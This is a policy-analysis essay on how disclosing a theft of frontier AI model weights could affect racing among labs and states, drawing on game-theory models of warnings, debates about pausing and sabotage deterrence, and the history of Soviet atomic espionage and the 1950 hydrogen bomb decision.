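In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The Decoder reported that OpenAI, Google and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also condemned the practice. This visible solidarity is weak evidence about how announcing a theft of weights would affect racing, because companies don't publish their training schedules and distillation gives a rival much less than the weights would.

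### A model of warnings that speed up rivals

Ding studied a related problem, in which a lab that warns the public about a dangerous capability also reveals how advanced its research is. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased Mythos model had found serious flaws in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

The model has two labs. Lab A tests its own system, and if it finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, it either warns the public or stays silent. If it warns, outside defenders take precautions, such as patching software. Lab B, the rival, can't see whether A's research is advanced. It decides whether to keep to its planned schedule or speed up, which Ding calls pursuit.

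Speeding up is worth v_H to B if A is advanced, and a smaller amount, v_L, if A isn't. It costs B an amount c, plus a further h if the danger is real, because rushing then makes an accident more costly to risk. After a warning, B knows that the danger is real. It gains by speeding up only if it thinks the chance that A is advanced is above the pursuit threshold:

u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

If catching up is worth 10 when A is advanced and nothing when it isn't, and c and h are both 2, the threshold is 0.4.

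Lab A gains b from warning, including the value of the precautions and any outside reward. Reporting also causes it a loss that varies from case to case between 0 and a maximum C. When B speeds up, A loses a further K_H if A is advanced and K_L otherwise. K_H is larger because an advanced lab has a more valuable lead to lose.

Let q be the share of labs with a dangerous finding that are advanced. If q is no higher than u, warnings never cause pursuit. If q is higher, they sometimes do. But B can't respond to every warning by speeding up unless the benefit of reporting is very high. If it did, so many advanced labs would stay silent that most warnings would come from less advanced ones, and B would lose by chasing them. In equilibrium B speeds up with probability

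x = the smaller of 1 and b/b†, where b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L) / (q − u).

B speeds up after every warning when the benefit reaches the critical level b†. With q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 2 and K_L = 1, b† = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1)/0.2 = 2.8. A benefit of 1.4 then gives a pursuit probability of 0.5, and a benefit of 2.1 gives 0.75. The table also shows the reporting rates when costs are spread evenly between 0 and 5. In its last column, A can also send defenders a confidential report that is worth 1.9 and that B can't see.

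| | Benefit 1.4 | Benefit 2.1 | Benefit 2.1, with confidential option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that warn publicly | 8% | 12% | 18% |
| Advanced labs that report confidentially | n/a | n/a | 20% |
| Less advanced labs that warn publicly | 18% | 27% | 40% |
| B's belief that a lab giving a public warning is advanced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that B speeds up after a public warning | 50% | 75% | 10% |

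All the reporting rates are shares of labs with a dangerous finding. Advanced labs stay silent more often in the first two columns, even though their evidence is just as good. When the benefit rises from 1.4 to 2.1, more labs of both kinds report, but B's belief stays at 0.4. B speeds up more often, which deters just enough advanced labs to keep the mix of labs issuing warnings the same. The chance that a dangerous finding leads to a warning and then to pursuit rises from 6 percent to 13.5 percent, but an official who checked only which labs were issuing warnings would miss the faster race.

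The confidential option lets some advanced labs alert defenders without alerting B. The probability that B pursues after a public warning falls to 10 percent, and the share of advanced labs that report, publicly or confidentially, rises from 12 to 38 percent. B's belief after a public warning is still 0.4. If it fell lower, B would stop pursuing, and advanced labs would have no reason to use the confidential channel, which is less rewarding.

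Ding also finds that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident if the lab giving them has no other reward for doing so. Such a lab would accept the burden of reporting and the added competition only if it expected the precautions to lower the risk more than the extra racing raised it. A lab with other rewards might issue a warning even if it made an accident more likely.

### From warnings to thefts

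Ding's model concerns warnings about a hazard, and a theft differs from a hazard in several ways that affect the result. The incentive to stay silent is the part of the model that applies most directly to theft. The company with the most valuable unreleased model has the most to lose if its rivals speed up, so it has the strongest reason to keep a theft secret. If announcements are voluntary, the thefts that competitors hear about may therefore involve less advanced models than the thefts that stay secret.

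News of a theft is weaker evidence of the victim's progress than news of a dangerous finding. Ding assumes that dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, and spies presumably prefer advanced models too. But they also take what they can reach, which may be a less advanced model with poor security.

A theft notice also gives rivals less reason for caution than a hazard warning does. A rival building similar technology learns from a hazard warning that haste is riskier than it thought, and h represents this effect in the threshold. A stolen copy without safeguards may be dangerous to everyone, but it doesn't make the rival's own research more hazardous. In the example, setting h to zero halves the threshold to 0.2 and lowers the critical benefit to 2.2. At a benefit of 1.4, the chance of pursuit then rises from 50 to 64 percent.

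The benefit of reporting is probably smaller too. After a hazard warning, defenders usually have something to fix. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos. The large US firms with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed from their software, compared with Chinese and Russian firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded. After a theft, other labs can look for the same intruder and defenders can prepare for attacks by the stolen model, but nobody can patch the thief's copy. In Ding's model, a smaller benefit means fewer announcements and, below the critical level, less pursuit after each one. If the benefit is no greater than K_L, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody reports, though Ding thinks it less plausible than the one with warnings.

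The most important difference is that Ding's lab chooses whether to speak, while the victim of a theft may have no choice, because a law may require a report, an official may announce the theft, or a journalist may find out. B takes into account that advanced labs often stay silent when they can. If they couldn't, B's belief in the example would be 0.6 instead of 0.4, and B would speed up every time. Ding makes the same point about compulsory hazard reports. By this reasoning, a leak or a legally required notice about an unreleased model would provoke rivals more than a voluntary announcement by the company.

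All of this assumes that B has spare capacity to speed up. A developer already using all its chips and staff could go faster only by taking resources from safety work or dropping tests. That would be racing in the harmful sense, but its managers would do it only if they thought the extra speed was worth the risk, and many would already have weighed that before the theft.

### When a rival gives up

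News of progress can also discourage a rival. The results above assume that B could still catch A. If A's lead is out of reach, Ding notes, speeding up is worth less against an advanced lab than against an ordinary one, and the effect of the news reverses. Suppose that speeding up brings B a net gain of 2 against an ordinary lab but a net loss of 2 against one it can't catch. B then speeds up only if it thinks the chance that A is out of reach is below one half. If the news raises B's estimate of that chance from 0.4 to 0.6, B decides not to speed up.

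An announced theft could lead some competitors to drop out of the race if it revealed an unreleased model far better than anything on sale. A small developer might stop training its own models and build products on other companies' models instead. But the announcement would also show that a competitor can erase even a very large lead by copying a file. A state that gave up on catching the leader through research could turn to theft. The companies most likely to drop out are those that are well behind and unwilling to steal, and their departure would do little to ease the pressure on the leader.

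### The argument for pausing until models are secure

The leader might also slow down, because a lead is worth less if a thief can keep erasing it. If the thief needs two months to steal each new model and get it running, the leader will never be more than about two months ahead, however much it spends. It would do better to pause and fix its security, because while paused it produces nothing new to steal.

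Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the threat of theft as one argument against racing to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches the most competent people at every cognitive task. Supporters of such a race hope to get far enough ahead to be able to dominate every other state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that rivals may always be able to catch up by stealing the weights, if they have the skill to use and improve them, and may also resort to sabotage. In their example, a state's payoff is initially 4 if it races alone and 3 if neither side races. They lower the 4 to 3 to account for theft, sabotage and other doubts about domination, which leaves a state no reason to race against one that is holding back. They intend the numbers only as a ranking and don't regard the argument as conclusive, partly because companies might use AI to improve their security.

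How long could a leader afford to stop? Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion is fastest when the gap is wide and fades as the follower catches up. With constant research speeds, the follower draws level with a leader that has stopped after

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a) months,

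where G is the gap in capability, a is the monthly progress from the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Gan takes two judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: that the follower is about six months behind, and that it would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. In the full version of the model, in which research accelerates, these imply that the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion. Halving the diffusion rate, which stands in for better security, lengthens the longest pause the leader can take without losing its lead from 12 to 15.2 months. So better security would buy the leader a longer pause.

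But a theft also shrinks the gap at the start of the pause. In the constant-speed formula, with the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, halving the gap cuts the available time from 12 months to about 8. If the thief has the leader's best model, the gap is gone and the leader can't pause at all without risking its position, unless the thief lacks the chips or skill to use it.

For this reason many people in the industry would draw the opposite conclusion and hurry. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that it is essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, and that they have only a limited time to set the terms of the competition. According to The Decoder, the American lead is 12 to 24 months in the future Anthropic prefers. A company with this outlook would see a two-month lead as an emergency and would expect to lose what remained of it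 by pausing.

Aschenbrenner expected that a country close to superintelligence but with poor security would have to choose between continuing development, which would hand the technology to China, and waiting for a crash security program, which might lose it the lead. He most feared the theft of a model that could automate AI research. The thief could then race ahead without safety precautions, and he thought the United States would have to race too. He also thought that strong protection for weights would take years to build. If so, a pause of 8 or even 15 months would end before the models were secure.

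Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own ranking gives some support to this reply. In it, a state whose rival races gets 1 for racing too and 0 for holding back. A government that has just stolen a frontier model looks much like one that is racing, even if it took the model to study it or to use its hacking abilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no state is certain to race whatever its rival does, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. They aren't sure that racing would be right even against a rival certain to race.

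A full pause makes the most sense if the thief has lasting access, which a single theft doesn't show. The thief may have relied on one employee or one software flaw, and the victim will try to close that route after finding it. The company seems more likely to keep training but hold its newest model on a few well-guarded machines. That would still slow it somewhat, by delaying the release and limiting its own researchers' use of the model.

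The victim already knows about the theft, so it can reach these conclusions without an announcement. A leader that pauses alone may lose its place to a domestic competitor, and an announcement could make a pause easier by giving other labs the same reason to stop. It could also make a pause harder, because the executives who proposed one would have to defend it to people who had just learned how small the lead was.

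### Third states and the threat of sabotage

States other than the victim and the thief would also learn from an announcement that two rival powers now have the model, and some might consider sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will disable the AI projects of any rival that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. That doctrine depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages a project before it succeeds. If every power expects this, none should attempt such a bid.

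*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible sabotage measures ranging from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. It cites precedents such as the US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program. It argues that such a system can be stable only if each side can see enough of what the others are doing and can sabotage it.

A theft could strengthen or weaken a third state's reasons for sabotage. MAIM is meant to prevent a monopoly, which is less likely when two powers have the same model. But two powers racing each other may take less care, and a state that feared an accident would now have two projects to worry about. It would also have to disable both, since attacking only one would give the other the lead. Bombing a data center would not eliminate the stolen weights if the thief had kept copies elsewhere.

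Critics of MAIM doubt that states can observe enough to make it work. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centers are unreliable guides to progress because a new algorithm can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 for this reason. A state could miss a breakthrough, or mistake an ordinary stockpile of chips for a rush to build superintelligence and attack without cause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* adds that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress.

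Third states would learn from the announcement that the weights had been stolen, but not how many chips the thief could use or whether it could build a successor to the stolen model. A nervous government could assume the worst, which is the kind of false alarm Arnold worries about.

Theft also poses a problem for MAIM itself, which depends on states spying on each other's projects. Arnold points out that there is a fine line between watching a rival and stealing its secrets to get ahead. A thief could therefore claim that it only wanted to see how far the victim had got, while the victim would see a rival trying to win the race.

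Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want states to talk regularly about red lines and to verify what the others are building. Their clearest red line is AI that conducts AI research fully autonomously. By that standard, third states would have good reason to threaten sabotage if the stolen model could do AI research without humans, and little reason otherwise.

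A worried third state might accept a promise that neither power would use the technology to dominate it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) analyzes how a state close to a decisive advantage could make such a promise believable, for instance by limiting its own options or making a sacrifice up front, so that a fearful rival doesn't attack first. A victim that has announced the theft can at least try this openly, but the thief will have trouble doing so while it denies having the model.

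Few states could threaten the United States or China in this way. Hendrycks and Khoja mention that Russia, whose AI program is weak, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. News of a successful theft would sustain that hope, so it might make such a state less inclined to attack and more inclined to attempt its own theft.

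## Soviet atomic espionage and the arms race of 1945 to 1950

The closest historical parallel to the theft of a frontier model is Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, one of the most important Soviet spies there, confessed in London four days before President Truman announced on January 31, 1950, that the United States would pursue the hydrogen bomb. The exposure of Fuchs came too late to explain Truman's decision and had only a modest effect on the orders that followed, although Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* credited the confession with prompting an all-out program to develop the bomb.

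This is a single case, and publicity would probably matter more after a theft of AI weights than it did here. The US government already owned its bomb program, so news of the theft could not alarm rival American developers or lead to nationalization. The public had also known for four months that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. With AI, news of a theft might be the first sign that a rival had caught up.

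### What the spies gave the Soviet program

Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis. He came to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, with a British delegation in 1944. He and Ted Hall, an American physicist who was still a teenager, separately gave Soviet agents the design of the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. The bomb used conventional explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction began. The design was especially useful because the Western allies controlled most of the high-grade uranium ore, and the Soviet Union would have struggled to make enough material for a simpler uranium bomb. Getting the design from two sources also reassured Soviet officials that it wasn't an American trick, and they copied it for their first test.

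The Soviet program also drew on the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that the American government published in August 1945. The report showed which methods of producing bomb material were worth trying. Soviet engineers used it as a textbook and relied on spies for much of what it left out.

The historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, so spying saved it two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that it saved much time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he agrees that it spared them a lot of uncertainty. Early American estimates were lower than Holloway's. Earl Long, a chemist who had worked with Fuchs, put the saving at a year, according to *Official U.S. Discussions* (1950) in the Press, a New Zealand newspaper. Senators who had heard secret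 testimony from the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, said "many months", according to another report in the Press (1950).

Soviet scientists learned how to make a bomb but still had to build the reactors and plants. A thief of AI weights, by contrast, would have a finished product but little of the knowledge behind it.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1945 | Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defects with evidence of a spy ring |
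| February 1946 | The Canadian spy ring becomes public |
| August 1946 | Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act |
| August 29, 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| August–September 1949 | American and British investigators identify Fuchs |
| September 23, 1949 | Truman announces the Soviet test |
| October 5, 1949 | Lewis Strauss, an atomic energy commissioner, proposes a hydrogen bomb effort |
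| November 1949 | The secret debate over the hydrogen bomb leaks |
| January 27, 1950 | Fuchs confesses in London |
| January 31, 1950 | Truman announces that work on the hydrogen bomb will continue |
| February 2–3, 1950 | British police arrest Fuchs and the case becomes public |
| February 24, 1950 | The defense secretary asks for an "all-out program" |
| March 10, 1950 | Truman orders preparations for producing hydrogen bomb materials |
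| June 25, 1950 | The Korean War begins |

### The Canadian spy ring

Governments kept the Gouzenko affair quiet for the first five months, and knowing about the spying privately didn't stop them from talking. Canada's prime minister told Truman and the British prime minister about the spy ring within weeks of Gouzenko's defection. The three leaders still proposed international control of atomic energy in November 1945, and in December the Soviet government agreed to help set up a United Nations commission on it.

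News of Soviet atomic spying broke in February 1946, while Congress was rewriting the law on atomic energy. One of the exposed spies, the British scientist Alan Nunn May, was sentenced to ten years in prison. Stars and Stripes (1950) recalled his case when Fuchs made similar headlines. Senator Brien McMahon's bill had at first offered some exchange of scientific information with other countries. According to Andrew Brown, the version Truman signed in August made passing on "restricted data" punishable by death, even if the data were civilian.

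Most legislators learned of the spying only when the public did, so the exposure probably helped make the act stricter. But many of them already wanted to protect the American monopoly, and it's hard to say how much milder the act would otherwise have been. The act immediately cut Britain off from American work, although Britain had sent scientists to the Manhattan Project. Britain went on to build its own bomb, but the act was at most one reason for that, because in September 1945 Britain had already begun contingency plans for producing plutonium.

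### From the Soviet test to the hydrogen bomb

American instruments detected radioactive traces of the Soviet test in September 1949. Truman was at first inclined to keep the discovery secret to avoid a panic, according to Wellerstein's *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (2021). His advisers replied that the Soviet government would probably announce the test soon anyway, and that the United States should appear calm. Truman then disclosed an "atomic explosion" without calling it a bomb. The Soviet news agency blamed the blast on construction work but reminded readers that Moscow had claimed to know the secret of the bomb since 1947, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*.

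The officials who first called for a stronger response would have known about the test without an announcement. *Atomic Shield*, the official history by Hewlett and Duncan, covers their discussions day by day. Within a week, Strauss was drafting a memo to his colleagues on the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the bomb program, arguing that the United States needed a "quantum jump" in weapons to regain its absolute superiority. The staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also wanted a new effort. Truman seemed to know nothing about the hydrogen bomb, but when an adviser told him of Strauss's idea, he wanted the issue brought to him quickly.

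Publicity may have brought the new weapon more supporters. Wendell Latimer, a Berkeley chemist worried by the Soviet test, won over the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who was lobbying for the weapon in Washington within days. But publicity made Truman more cautious about asking Congress for money. In early October he refused to send a last-minute request for new plants, partly because it would make the government seem to be overreacting to the test.

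The commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and in November three of the five commissioners opposed all-out development. The military's case for building the bomb didn't depend on espionage. On November 23 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon.

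A leak then made the hydrogen bomb a public issue before news of the spying could have done so. On November 1, Senator Edwin Johnson, arguing on television for strict atomic secrecy, revealed that American scientists wanted a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one used on Nagasaki. The Washington Post put his remarks on its front page on November 18, and by late January senators and scientists were debating the weapon openly. When Truman approved it, he told David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, that a quiet examination would have been possible without Johnson's remark, but that people were now so excited that he had no choice. Wellerstein concludes that the leak probably forced Truman's decision.

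Truman may have exaggerated the leak's influence, since Lilienthal opposed the decision and blaming a senator was an easy way to end the conversation. The Joint Chiefs and the leaders of the Joint Committee, who had their own secret briefings, already supported the weapon, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson was leaning that way. The leak better explains why Truman decided in January than why he said yes. The episode shows that publicity can hurry a government into a race, but the leak revealed the government's own plan for a weapon and had nothing to do with the Soviet theft.

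The leak also made the government more secretive. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said only that work on the weapon would "continue". In a secret order to the commission, he barred officials from releasing anything more about it without his approval.

### Who in Washington knew about Fuchs

Investigators had identified Fuchs months earlier through Venona, an American project to decipher Soviet intelligence messages. AFSA (1950), the armed forces' codebreaking agency, dated the identification to August 1949, and CIA's *Venona Part I Documents Illustrating US Response to Soviet Espionage* lists an FBI memo on him from September 26.

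Strauss is the one senior participant in the hydrogen bomb debate who clearly had a warning about Fuchs. *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (McMillan, 2018) reports that the FBI told Strauss as early as October 1949 that it suspected him. Strauss had already drafted his hydrogen bomb memo by September 30, so the tip probably didn't inspire it. He responded to the tip by looking for other disloyal scientists. He asked the Manhattan Project's wartime director about Oppenheimer and his brother, who had left-wing pasts, and spent an hour with Hoover. He grew more suspicious when Oppenheimer told him later in October that the Soviet Union might negotiate over the hydrogen bomb.

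Historians disagree about when Truman learned of the confession. McMillan says it was February 1, the day after his hydrogen bomb decision, while an account from Oxford University Press (2013) says it was a few days before the decision. McMillan's date fits the other evidence better. Hoover told Strauss of the confession the same day Truman learned of it, and Strauss told the other commissioners on February 2. In a memo recording Strauss's reaction, quoted in *The G-Men and the H-Bomb*, Hoover referred to the hydrogen bomb decision as one Truman had made "a few days ago". A note in the Truman Library (1950) shows that Acheson was still learning basic facts about the case on February 3.

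Even if the earlier date is right, the Fuchs case could have had little effect on Truman's decision. By January 26, a day before the confession, Acheson's staff had finished the paper that became the basis of that decision. The paper recommended finding out whether the weapon would work, because the State Department saw little reason to think that the Soviet Union would hold back from developing one. The decision also led to *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's review of American strategy, whose terms of reference cite the Soviet Union's probable atomic bombs and possible hydrogen bombs.

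### The production order of March 1950

Fuchs had a clearer influence on the next step. Robert LeBaron, the military's liaison to the commission, asked Generals Kenneth Nichols and Herbert Loper to assess the damage. They concluded that what Fuchs knew could significantly increase Soviet capabilities. LeBaron inferred that the Soviet Union might be much closer to a hydrogen bomb than anyone had believed. Defense Secretary Louis Johnson sent the assessment to the White House and on February 24 proposed an "all-out program". On March 10 Truman made the work more urgent and told the commission to prepare to produce thermonuclear materials in quantity.

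*The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) says that the revelations definitely influenced this order. But many officials had wanted production before they knew about Fuchs. On January 20 the Joint Committee had agreed that the country should start building production plants while scientists were still testing whether the weapon would work. On January 31 the defense secretary had struck out a clause postponing the production decision. By February 10 the commission was already planning to make more material than the tests required.

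There is little sign that Truman would have decided differently about the hydrogen bomb without the publicity around Fuchs's confession. Nichols and Loper were assessing what Fuchs had known, and they could have written the same report if Britain had kept the confession secret. The Joint Committee did not read the full confession until March 10, the day of Truman's order, according to *Senator McMahon "Shocked"*. Hirsch and Mathews do call publicity a major factor in rallying support for the hydrogen bomb, and Truman might have faced more resistance to the order without it.

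The order could change how the country used its reactors and engineers, but it couldn't make the science go much faster. Henry Smyth, a commissioner, pointed out on March 1 that nobody on the commission's staff or the liaison committee had suggested how to speed up the effort, and according to the report that Truman approved, there was no way to hasten the essential tests. A reactor that makes a kilogram of tritium, a form of hydrogen that the bomb seemed to need, could instead make about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. A week after the order, the commission indefinitely postponed a General Electric reactor meant to generate electricity, and about half the laboratory's staff went to work for the plants that made bomb materials. The race was only part of the reason, because the reactor's design also had problems.

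The alarm about Fuchs was also largely mistaken. He had attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb in April 1946, but the design discussed there didn't work. Later in 1950, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues showed that it would need enormous amounts of tritium and that its fuel probably wouldn't keep burning. In a secret history written in 1952, the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that a Soviet program based on what Fuchs had passed on would have failed in the same way. Oppenheimer had said much the same when Fuchs was exposed. However, Russian documents released since then show that Fuchs also passed on a more promising idea in 1948, though Soviet scientists didn't use it at the time.

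The overestimate came from a classified assessment, so keeping the espionage secret would not have prevented it. Officials assessing a theft of weights could make a similar mistake if they assumed that the thief had the chips and skill to use the model fully.

Later expansion had other causes too. According to the Nuclear Museum, Truman asked DuPont in July 1950 to build a new site to produce plutonium and tritium, but by then the United States was fighting in Korea.

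| Decision | News of Soviet capability | Private knowledge of the spying | Public knowledge of the spying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy rules of 1946 | No effect, since there was no Soviet bomb | Probably little | Probably made them stricter |
| Hydrogen bomb decision, January 1950 | Main cause | No clear effect | Came too late |
| Production order, March 1950 | Main cause | Added urgency | Added political support |
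| New production site, July 1950 | Important, along with the Korean War | Probably little | Probably little |

### Hostility, politics and allies

In the race models, a scandal makes a race more dangerous by raising enmity. By 1950 American officials were already so hostile to the Soviet Union that a scandal could add little. Two weeks before Fuchs's spying became public, McMahon told colleagues that "total power in the hands of total evil will equal destruction." On February 9, after the exposure, Truman told reporters he saw no need for a new approach to the Soviet Union on atomic weapons, according to the FAS newsletter. Some members of Congress began to speculate about a preventive war, as the Otago Daily Times' *Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) reported from Newsweek, but the hydrogen bomb announcement came the same week and could equally have been the cause.

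The public was less hostile than its leaders. McMillan cites a Gallup poll from early 1950 in which people supported Truman's hydrogen bomb decision by 73 to 18 percent, but half of them still wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviet Union before building the weapon. Truman had announced the decision only days before Fuchs's arrest, so most people probably answered after hearing about the spy. News of the theft evidently had not turned them all against talks.

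The exposure did more damage inside the United States. On February 9, a week after Fuchs's arrest, Senator Joseph McCarthy claimed that communists were working in the State Department. Fuchs made such charges easier to believe, because he was a communist who had given away the country's most important secret. McCarthy could have made his charge without the Fuchs case, since communists had just won the civil war in China, and Alger Hiss, a former State Department official accused of spying, had been convicted of perjury in January.

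Fuchs's confession also led the FBI to his American courier, Harry Gold, and from Gold to Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. At their sentencing in 1951, the judge blamed them for the Korean War, and the government executed them in 1953. Investigators could have identified all three without telling the public about Fuchs, though trials would have made the secret hard to keep for long.

The domestic effect that mattered most for the arms race may have been on scientists who wanted restraint. Strauss told Hoover that the Fuchs case would make many of them "very careful of what they say publicly." The case also increased suspicion of Oppenheimer, who lost his security clearance in 1954. But within days of the news, a dozen physicists still called for a pledge never to use the hydrogen bomb first, and Bethe attacked the weapon in Scientific American that spring. The commission objected to technical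 details in his article and made the publisher destroy about 3,000 copies. The magazine then printed a version without those details.

Fuchs had come to Los Alamos as part of the British delegation, so his exposure also embarrassed Britain. Some congressmen expected it to increase opposition to sharing atomic secrets with Britain and Canada. *What's the context* (2020), by the UK Government's historians, says it "sent shock waves" through atomic cooperation that was already strained. In March 1949 the British ambassador had heard that Washington might soon be ready for broad talks, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949). But by late September the acting secretary of state saw little hope of closing the gap between the two sides.

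The Fuchs case made it harder for the United States and Britain to reach an agreement, but they kept trying. In April, the Gisborne Herald's *U.S. "Atom Envoy" to Revive Talks with Britain* (1950) reported a new American effort. Even Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's keenest advocate, would not rule out working with British scientists again. The two countries did not resume close cooperation on nuclear weapons until 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb.

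### The theft that stayed secret

In the Venona project, the US government decoded Soviet messages and kept what it learned to itself. In 1948, the codebreaker Meredith Gardner asked the FBI for copies of intercepted Soviet commercial messages from 1944, which helped him make major progress in breaking the code, according to the Nuclear Museum. The government didn't release the messages until 1995.

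Fuchs and Hall both gave the Soviets information about the plutonium bomb, and Venona decrypts led investigators to both. Fuchs confessed, so Britain could prosecute him without revealing the decrypts. Hall denied everything when the FBI questioned him. The government had no other evidence it was willing to use in court, so it let him go, and more than forty years passed before the public learned what he had done. His case led to no hearings and no new demands for weapons. But because the public already knew about Fuchs, Hall's case can't show how Americans would have reacted if both cases had stayed secret.

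Secrecy let the Venona codebreakers keep working through old Soviet messages without revealing which ones they had read. But for much of the time that the project was secret, Moscow knew more about it than the American public did. Soviet intelligence had an informant among the codebreakers, and Kim Philby, a Soviet agent who was Britain's intelligence liaison in Washington, learned about Venona in 1949.

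Even within the government, some people who needed the information didn't get it. In February 1950 a CIA official complained that the analysts who estimated Soviet atomic progress were not receiving relevant counterespionage information, and in March the agency was still trying to get it from the FBI (CIA, *Procurement from FBI of Counterespionage Information Having Positive Intelligence Value*, 1950). Better information might have helped the analysts judge how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb before its 1949 test surprised Washington.

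President Truman may not have known about the decrypts. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who led a commission on government secrecy in the 1990s, concluded from an FBI memo of October 1949 that nobody ever told Truman about them. According to the CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence (2000), Truman always insisted that wartime espionage had been insignificant and that Republicans had trumped up the issue. Americans argued for decades over whether Julius Rosenberg had been a spy, while the government withheld messages that would have helped settle the question.

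## Calls for nationalization and tighter state control

Private companies own the leading AI models, so after an announced theft, people who want more state control could argue that a company had failed to protect something the country depends on. Nobody could demand a government takeover after the Fuchs case, because the US government already owned its bomb program. Judging by earlier spy scandals and by what Washington did in 2026, the most likely results are security rules, export controls and suspicion of foreign-born staff. Nationalization is much less likely. Publicity matters most for measures that need an act of Congress, because a president who learns of a theft privately can do a good deal by order.

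### How a theft becomes a threat to survival

Securitization is political scientists' term for one way that governments gain exceptional powers. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gives the standard account. A speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that the state or something else people value faces a threat to its survival. If an audience accepts this, the speaker can justify measures that break the normal rules of politics, such as secrecy or limits on people's rights. If the audience doesn't accept it, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move". Securitization doesn't require the threat to be real. It also doesn't require the government to adopt the measures, as long as enough people would tolerate them.

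A theft of weights fits this pattern quite well. An official could say that a hostile state now has the country's most powerful technology, that it will soon be too late to respond, and that only the government can protect the next model. But the process could fail at any step.

Whoever announces the theft may be poorly suited to call for tighter state control. President Trump has called fears about AI alignment a "hoax" and promised not to hinder the industry (ABC News, 2026, *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'*). He could still treat Chinese spies as a danger without admitting that AI itself is one. His director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over the White House's AI portfolio in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so the official in charge of AI policy would probably be among the first to hear of a theft. The victim company would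 have less reason to publicize it, since doing so would reveal the company's own failure and invite government intervention.

The threat may also seem remote, because the company still has its model after the theft, its customers notice nothing, and nobody is hurt. Officials would find it easier to alarm people about a model known for hacking than about one that most people use to write emails.

Anyone calling for nationalization or tighter state control would also have to persuade different audiences. Thierry Balzacq, in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005), distinguished the public's moral support from the formal support of the body that must approve a measure. Voters might be outraged by a theft while Congress blamed the company or the administration and passed nothing.

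People who accept that the threat is real may still prefer ordinary remedies, such as fines or security standards, to nationalization. Courts can also block a government takeover. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress.

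The government can tighten control without persuading a large audience, because a few officials and cleared legislators can accept a threat in private. Once people regard a whole field as a matter of national security, officials no longer have to argue each case. AI is already partly seen this way. In 2024 Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared its potential to the Manhattan Project while promoting an export-control bill. The White House also acted without a publicly revealed theft in June 2026, when it issued an order restricting Anthropic's Mythos model to US citizens.

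### The Cox Report and Wen Ho Lee

The best historical test is a suspected Chinese theft of American nuclear secrets in the 1990s, because the government handled it quietly for more than three years before the public found out.

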